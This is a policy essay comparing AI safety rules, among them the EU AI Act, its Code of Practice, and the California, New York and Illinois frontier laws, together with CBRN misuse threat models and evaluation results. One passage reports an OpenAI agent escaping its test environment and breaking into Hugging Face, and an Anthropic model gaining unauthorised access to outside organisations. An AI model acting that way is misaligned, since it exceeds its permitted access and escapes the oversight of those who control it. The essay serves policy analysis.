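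A developer cannot measure the hazard in a training set of that size the way an engineer can weigh the methyl isocyanate in a tank. Bengio and colleagues note that it is hard to be sure a filter has caught everything. If a gap comes to light after training, the developer may have to train the model again. Knowledge is also harder to separate than chemicals. A model that has learned general chemistry and reasons well may work out some of what the filter removed, or use a document that a user supplies. Filtering will probably protect less as models get better at reasoning, though by how much is uncertain. Filtering can also make the product worse, since a model without virology is less useful to virologists, whereas a plant that stores less of an intermediate can still make the same pesticide.

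The order of the questions carries over best. Since 2008, New Jersey has required chemical plants that handle the most hazardous substances to review inherently safer options and explain in writing why they reject any of them, but the state does not choose the design. An AI version would have a developer record, before training, whether each product needs a given dangerous capability, what would be lost by leaving it out, and, if the developer decides to keep it, why it relies on barriers. That is a modest duty, and developers could treat it as box-ticking, as they could any other paper requirement. But they would have to consider the question while the answer can still change the model, which none of the software duties in the table quite requires.

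### Guidance written for AI developers

Governments have already adapted the software practices for AI several times, nearly always to protect the AI system from attackers. The earliest joint effort was the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published in November 2023 with backing from agencies in eighteen countries. The Guidelines, which remain advisory, cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They adopt CISA's principle that providers should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes. They address poisoned data, stolen models and inputs that make a system misbehave, and advise developers to release a model only after testing that includes simulated attacks.

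NIST's supplement, Special Publication 800-218A, followed in July 2024 and is final. Booth and colleagues go through the tasks in the Secure Software Development Framework, rate each one high, medium or low in priority, and add advice for AI. Some of the advice is demanding, such as that developers should keep model weights apart from training data, allow only indirect access to the weights and consider preventing all human access. The threats they name include poisoned data, stolen weights and hostile prompts that disable a service. They do not list helping a user who wants to make a weapon, and they state that the publication addresses only cybersecurity risk. It also leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems, the stages at which monitoring and access control apply. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the supplement, but NIST did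 not withdraw the supplement.

Britain turned the joint Guidelines into a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its thirteen principles range from staff training to the safe disposal of old models. Under one useful provision, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again, which partly addresses the concern about products that change after sale. Under another, they should check that a model's answers do not let users reconstruct its private data or gain unintended influence over the system. Both provisions address risks to the system. ETSI, a European standards body, published the code's contents as a technical specification in 2025 and announced a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard is a firmer reference for buyers and auditors than a government code, but it is still voluntary.

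NIST's AI 800-1 is the exception. The draft covers deliberate misuse that harms public safety or national security, with separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. It sets seven objectives: identify the risk of misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor and respond afterwards, and disclose how all this was done. The theft objective refers to the Secure Software Development Framework, which makes the software practices one part of a larger scheme. That seems right, because protecting the system is necessary for public safety but not sufficient. A stolen model can lose its safeguards, but a customer can still misuse a model that is perfectly protected.

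NIST also calls existing safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and says that few techniques exist for judging them under real conditions. The practices it recommends are voluntary, and a developer may substitute its own if it records why they are at least as good.

NIST issued the second version of the draft in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of technology rules, lists the draft's status since then as "processing consultation", and no final version seems to have followed. NIST's newer drafts return to protecting systems. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers cybersecurity risk, and NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December on a new classification of attacks on AI systems and the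 defences against them.

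## What frontier AI laws already require

Two laws now bind the companies that train the most capable models, whereas NIST and Britain's cyber agency can only advise them. The EU's AI Act has applied to these companies since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026. Legislatures have passed two more laws, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law. The RAISE Act and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws cover AI help with CBRN weapons and other large-scale dangers, such as cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control.

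### Compute and revenue as triggers

Each law picks out its models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU threshold for the strictest duties is 10^25 operations. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model above this threshold has "systemic risk", and that the European Commission can also designate a model below it. The three states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserve most of their duties for a "large frontier developer", whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

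A common rough estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^25 operations. It would be subject to the EU's strictest duties but not to any of the three state laws.

| Law | Who is covered | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
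| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission; no revenue test | Duties since 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
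| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds as California | Registration from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same as New York |

The penalties differ far more than the thresholds. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach that sum.

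Compute is a convenient trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts and so know early which rules will apply, but it is a poor measure of danger. Training methods improve, so a model below the threshold today may do what only a model above it could do two years ago. All four laws also cover only general-purpose models, so a specialised model for designing proteins or viruses would probably fall outside them however much compute it used. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's lawmakers acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The Commission can respond more quickly by designating a smaller model.

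The revenue test exempts start-ups from much of the paperwork, though a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A well-funded company with few customers could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have to do little more than publish a basic report, give notice of serious incidents, be honest about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. The first three duties carry no fine for such a company, because the main penalty clause in each state law covers only large developers.

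### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and public security that can spread at scale. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that guide its interpretation, gives lower barriers to developing weapons as an example. The definition is close to the concept of foreseeable misuse, which product designers have to plan for.

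A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* then sets four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, and document the results
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it
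- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

These duties are in addition to those for every general-purpose model, such as providing technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the general duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

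For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to withdraw or recall a model. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

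Article 55 is short, and words such as "adequate" leave a developer unsure how much to do. The Act provides two ways to find out. European standards bodies can write a harmonised standard, and a developer that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until such a standard exists, a developer may rely on an approved code of practice. A developer that uses neither has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

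### The Code of Practice, commitment by commitment

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all. The Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and has ten commitments:

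1. Write a safety and security framework, follow it, review it at least once a year and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
3. Analyse each risk through tests of the model, outside information, scenarios of how harm could come about, and monitoring after release.
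4. Set criteria in advance for which risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it meets them.
5. Build in safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks.
6. Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and tampering.
7. Send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, with the reasons for judging its risks acceptable.
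8. Assign responsibility for each risk inside the company, and provide the staff and money to manage it.
9. Track and report serious incidents.
10. Keep records, and publish summaries where these would help to assess or reduce the risks.

Commitments 2 to 5 of the Code follow the order of a threat-modelling exercise. It lists data filtering, trained refusals, request monitoring and staged access as examples of safeguards, and the developer chooses among them. Under the Code, outside evaluators should also test a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

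Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the Code requires extensive measures against misuse. Much of Europe's advantage over the American laws therefore depends on a voluntary code. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55, and the Commission will presumably hold its alternative measures to a similar standard, but it has not yet done so in a published decision. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that developers' wide discretion and the industry's role in writing standards could weaken the rules in practice.

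### Whether the Act covers testing before release

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap, or at least an ambiguity, in the Act. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both formal requests for information on security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers object that the Act's research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

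IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes from two passages that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Article 3(63) leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. If that is right, a model that causes harm while still in the laboratory is not yet subject to Article 55.

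Other parts of the same law support the case for covering development. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, which would mean little if development were wholly exempt. Article 2(8) also keeps testing "in real world conditions" within the law, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and an agent that breaks out of a simulation was never meant to be in such a trial. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission took the view that a model's life begins with its main training run and that the duties apply throughout that life.

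In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies cannot assume the EU AI Act excludes models they use but never release. She notes that OpenAI's own report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in to an "internal-only research model". Recital 97 of the Act supports her argument. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk.

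The argument that the Act covers unreleased models still has two weak points. First, a recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it. Second, the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union, so a model used only by engineers in San Francisco may never meet that definition. The case for coverage is probably strongest for an unreleased model that a company uses to run services for Europeans, and weakest for an experimental model used only inside an American laboratory. No court has ruled on either situation.

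The dispute matters less for models that developers go on to sell. Article 55 applies to such a model on release at the latest, and a developer that did no testing beforehand would have no evaluation to show. The Act also plainly applies by the time customers have access to the model and could misuse it. But the exemption could prevent the Commission from intervening while the model is still being designed, or from penalising a developer for the harm that results if an unreleased model is stolen, is misused by an employee or escapes.

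### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. He signed a milder successor a year later, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. That law, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three ways. The one that concerns misuse is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon, excluding information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

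A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the protections it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. By the time it releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved. Making weights available for copying counts as release. The developer must also send the state emergency office regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance.

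California has largely avoided the European dispute over testing. SB 53 applies to anyone who has begun to train a frontier model, and its definition of risk covers development and storage as well as use. A developer therefore cannot claim to be exempt because a model was still in the laboratory. However, the state can penalise a developer only for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making false statements, or failing to follow its own framework.

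New York's RAISE bill originally went further. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, it would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself had judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law does not include that ban. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 replaced most of the original text with California's.

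The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, still differs in some ways. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten subjects. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law, charge its costs to the developers and write rules, including further reporting requirements. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office does not assess the model before accepting it, so the requirement is closer to a company register than a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

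The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, repeats the definitions and the ten subjects almost word for word. It also requires a filing that must be renewed every year. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes is the first such requirement in any state. The audit and the framework are not due until January 2028. *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (Nee) says developers must secure their model weights from January 2027, but the act covers weight security in the framework, so developers have another year.

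Law firms disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, because large developers operate in all three states. The second description fits the substance of the laws better, since one framework written with New York's level of detail should satisfy all three. The laws differ mostly in filings, deadlines and the Illinois audit.

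### China, South Korea and Britain

Of these three countries, South Korea comes closest to imposing a design-stage duty. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) classes its law, like the EU's, as product-safety regulation. Since January 2026, Korea's AI Basic Act has required developers of systems that meet a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. China regulates earlier in the process than any American state. Its 2023 rules on generative AI set requirements for training data, and many services offered to the public need a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator before launch. However, the tests focus on illegal and politically sensitive content,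 and only voluntary guidance covers in any detail the risk of AI helping people make weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with developers, and the country appears to have no statute that imposes a comparable duty.

### Who decides how much protection is enough

The table compares the EU and state laws with the parts of a security-by-design duty. The entries in the European column apply to developers that follow the Code.

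| Element | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreseeing misuse | Required, and must include CBRN weapons | The developer sets its own danger thresholds |
| Built-in safeguards | Must bring risk down to a level the developer can justify | The developer must apply the measures it has promised |
| Protecting the model | "Adequate" security required | The developer describes its practices and follows them |
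| Repair after release | The Commission can require changes or withdrawal | Incident reports, but no general duty to repair |
| Outside checking | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the Commission can test | An annual audit in Illinois from 2028; elsewhere the developer describes its use of outsiders |

In the American states, the developer decides how much protection is enough. SB 53 refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and lists a developer's failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" as a violation. The legislature stated that it meant to create more transparency, and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. The developer still decides under the Illinois audit requirement. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with the framework rules and has sound internal controls, but no clause requires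 the auditor to assess whether the company's safeguards would stop an attacker.

A law that holds developers to their own published promises can reward vagueness. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model and then skips a test, while another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate" and never arranges any. The first has broken the law and the second probably has not, although the first did more testing. New York's requirement that developers give details should narrow this loophole, depending on how strictly the new office interprets it. A developer can also weaken a promise that has become inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

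This approach has a reasonable defence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in ineffective measures, and that developers hold much of the expertise. SB 53 leaves developers to design their own practices, and the resulting evidence informs later policy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. The laws also make voluntary promises binding, so a company can no longer publish a policy and quietly ignore it. That is more than CISA's pledge achieved, but it does little about a developer whose published policy is weak from the start.

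The EU goes further, because Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risk as well as describe how they manage it. Under the Code, a developer that finds the risk unacceptable must not go ahead, which resembles the ban that New York dropped. The developer still writes the criteria, but must defend them to the AI Office, and the Commission can disagree and require stronger safeguards. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum failure rate for safeguards or a maximum uplift (the improvement in a person's ability to do harm with the model's help). The Cyber Resilience Act at least lists thirteen properties that a product must have where they are relevant.

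All four laws also have weaker requirements for a model's design than for its release. The state laws require a developer's framework to explain how it assesses whether a model "has capabilities" that could be catastrophic, which it can do by testing a model it has already trained. The Code applies earlier. It calls for risk assessment during training and forecasts of when future models will reach each level of danger, and it lists data filtering as a possible safeguard. But none of the four laws requires developers to record before training whether they could leave the hazard out, as New Jersey chemical plants must do for their processes.

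## Identifying the misuse a developer must guard against

Before choosing safeguards, a developer has to decide whom the safeguards should stop. A threat model for misuse, like the ones software teams write, describes who might misuse the AI model, what tasks they would want help with, and how many people they could hurt. The developer also has to estimate the AI model's uplift, meaning how much it would help those people beyond the other resources available to them. For example, a model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook.

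Developers mostly plan for both a novice with some technical training who wants to make a known weapon and an expert team that wants to make a new one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies, several of which include both types of attacker. Actual misuse has been harder to classify. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The users included state-backed research groups, according to Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. A developer that planned only for amateurs would have missed all five cases. Such research often has a peaceful purpose too, so five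 cases need not mean five weapons programmes, and they include only the people Anthropic noticed.

### Which stages of an attack a model can affect

A biological or chemical attack involves planning, obtaining materials, production and release, and a failure at any stage usually ends it. A general-purpose model mainly supplies knowledge. It can summarise scattered research, find mistakes in a plan and suggest why a laboratory procedure failed. That help matters most in planning and production, where past attackers have struggled. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts to use biological agents killed nobody. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than a dozen people.

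A chatbot cannot supply the materials for a chemical or biological weapon, and the companies that sell them are better placed than an AI developer to stop a suspicious purchase. The developer sees only a conversation and has to guess whether the user will ever enter a laboratory. Governments already restrict many of the ingredients of chemical weapons. The nearest equivalent in biology is DNA-synthesis screening. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which build it from a sequence the customer sends. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real laboratory with a plausible reason for the order. This screening works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight model that no developer can monitor.

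Screening in the United States is still largely voluntary, according to *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026). By June 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had joined calls for Congress to require screening. A bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would make sellers screen both customers and orders and keep records for later investigations. AI companies have an interest in this requirement because it puts part of the burden on another industry, but the argument for it is sound. As long as screening is voluntary, an attacker can look for a seller that does not screen, so it helps little if 49 of 50 companies do.

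In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that existing screening software often failed to recognise them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A developer can count screening as a second barrier, but should not assume in its threat model that every order will be screened.

### How the threats differ

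Most laws and policies group biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons together, often with cyberattacks. Attackers face different obstacles with each, so a model could make more of a difference to some of these threats than to others.

| Threat | What mainly limits an attacker | How harm grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | Knowledge and hands-on skill | A contagious agent can spread far beyond the people first exposed |
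| Chemical | Getting and handling dangerous materials in quantity | Roughly in line with the amount released |
| Radiological | Getting a strong radioactive source | Contamination stays mostly local |
| Nuclear | Getting weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, which hardly anyone but a state can make | One weapon can destroy a city |
| Cyber | Knowledge and time | An attacker can repeat the same attack on many targets at little extra cost |

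Developers put most of their testing effort into biology because a model could lower the barrier to causing biological harm, and that harm has no natural ceiling. Advice is much less useful to someone building a nuclear weapon, who still has to obtain material such as plutonium. OpenAI's policy, as METR summarises it, tracks biological and chemical weapons but has no category for radiological or nuclear ones. Anthropic's earlier thresholds covered all four types, but its two current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 name all four. Under those rules, a developer should keep at least a short record of why it thinks materials, not knowledge, are the barrier to a nuclear weapon.

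Cyberattack is the one case in which the model can carry out the whole attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI explained that a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and execute a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model.

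Cyber capability is also easier to measure than biological capability. Testers can build a copy of a network, let the model attack it and see whether it gets in. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a pandemic, so the evidence on biology comes instead from harmless laboratory work, written questions and expert opinion.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best of these substitutes is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off, and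 the other 76 to use the internet alone.

The participants worked on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff set a goal for each task and provided a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

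AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the figures are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

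The smaller results mostly favour AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the others completed the step in 21 cases. They also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, since the range includes 1, which means no effect, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.

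The participants' difficulties help explain why the effect was small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when participants needed to choose specific DNA fragments, the models often produced wrong sequences, and a novice could not tell that they were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual technique is easier to copy from a video. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model.

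The trial therefore gives a fair estimate of how much models from mid-2025 helped the average novice over eight weeks. It is a poor guide to the worst case, as Hong and colleagues warn. Participants worked four hours a day and had four hours of training in using AI, whereas a determined attacker could take a year and practise. However, participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which would stop many attackers. The average is also the wrong figure for a mass-casualty risk, because one capable person who succeeds can do enormous harm. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect confined to the most capable few.

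### Tests that compare models with experts

Written tests are far cheaper than laboratory trials, and their results are much more alarming. The Virology Capabilities Test uses questions with images to check whether a model can solve the kind of practical problems virologists meet at work. Experts averaged 22%, while Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to the system card Anthropic published in September 2026. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that OpenAI's model beat every earlier one on three benchmarks in tests run with OpenAI's content filters off.

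Such scores show that a model has specialist knowledge, but they don't show that a user could extract that knowledge and act on it. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on this test, and those models still did not detectably help novices finish the work. Experts who know the right terms wrote the test's questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Some tests may also overstate what a model can do. Anthropic, for example, plans to drop a test on getting past DNA-order screening because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work in a living cell. Low scores used to be more useful for safety decisions, since a model without the knowledge could hardly provide it, but the leading models no longer get low scores.

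Anthropic also asked specialists to work with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The specialists found order-of-magnitude errors and guessed doses, and the model tended to play down practical obstacles until challenged. It corrected its plan when users knew enough to object, but other users carried the mistakes forward.

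In a harmless version of the exercise, Anthropic gave teams of a biologist and an AI specialist 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The teams with plant-disease experts did only slightly better than those with general microbiologists, and graders could not reliably tell their work apart. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a larger exercise with the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for the work done with an earlier model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

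These exercises are closer to what a well-funded team might do than any multiple-choice test, but they lack a comparison group. People who have just used a tool for two days can't reliably judge what they would have managed without it, and graders can only estimate the time saved. A controlled study of experts is possible. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked trained biologists to predict the effects of a hypothetical organism before any publication had described them. The ten who used a then-current Claude model were not significantly more accurate than those who used web search. That model is long out of date, and a group of ten is too small to reveal anything but a very large effect. The group MCNAIR similarly objects that Anthropic's finding on novel weapons for Mythos 5.1 rests on very few experts, only three of them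 chemists, and urges Anthropic to expand the human tests and bring in independent assessors.

### Biological design tools

Biologists also use AI models called biological design tools, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, as chatbots learn from text, and propose new sequences with properties the user wants. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2023 that chatbots could increase the number of people able to cause harm, whereas design tools could increase the amount of harm a skilled person can cause. A design tool does little for a novice, because somebody still has to make and test the sequences it proposes.

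This distinction is weakening. An AI agent, a general-purpose model that can plan and use software, can run a design tool for someone who does not know how to use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that the combination may create risks that neither technology poses to the same degree alone. The laboratory trial gives reason for concern. Its participants failed at assembling DNA partly because chatbots got sequences wrong, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make far fewer such errors. Anthropic has begun to test the overlap directly by comparing Mythos 5.1 with 57 human specialists on a sequence-design task.

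The law treats the two kinds of model very differently. ESM3, a leading protein model, was trained with about 10^24 operations, according to its developer, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It is also debatable whether a protein model counts as "general-purpose". *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) concludes that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, and that it would be desirable to require developers of such models to assess and reduce the risks of misuse. But academic groups build many of these tools and publish them freely, and a university laboratory would struggle to meet duties written for a company with thousands of staff. Screening DNA orders may therefore be the more practical barrier for these models.

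### From a finding to a threshold

A developer applies a threat model by setting a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do for the threat to become serious. The developer tests models against the threshold and commits to stronger protection once one reaches it. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. The table lists four of them, and its last column shows what each developer compares the model against. Anthropic's entry comes from its Mythos 5.1 card and the others from METR's December 2025 comparison.

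| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential (CB-1) | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon (CB-2) | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Gives novices with relevant basic training meaningful help to create a known threat (High) | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people (Critical) | Tools available in 2021 |
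| Google DeepMind | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | Resources without generative AI |
| Microsoft | Meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled person with a known weapon, or to an expert with a new one (High) | Significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person with a known weapon, or helps an expert with a highly dangerous new one (Critical) | Not stated |

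Although the definitions look alike, the choice of comparison can decide whether a new model is found to provide significant uplift. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices would complete some task with the tools of 2021, 20 with the AI models already on the market, and 22 with a new model. The new model more than doubles their success rate compared with the 2021 tools, but raises it by a tenth compared with the models already available. A developer that used the second comparison could release a long series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, and never find significant uplift.

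Anthropic and OpenAI treat some models as having crossed the lower threshold before there is proof. Anthropic admits that it is hard to be sure, and has "conservatively treated" its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in biology and chemistry. This seems right even though the laboratory trial found no clear effect, because leaving out protection that was needed could lead to many deaths, while adding protection that wasn't needed would mean wrongly refusing some legitimate users.

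Judgement now matters most at the higher threshold. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 because it rarely produces new ideas, misjudges strategy and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch, but the company still restricted access to some of its biology abilities. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 had described the same judgement as much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company changed the threshold itself between the two decisions. A company may have good reasons to improve a definition as it learns more, but when its models are approaching the threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change improves the definition or weakens it. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is still below CB-2, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have put it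 above.

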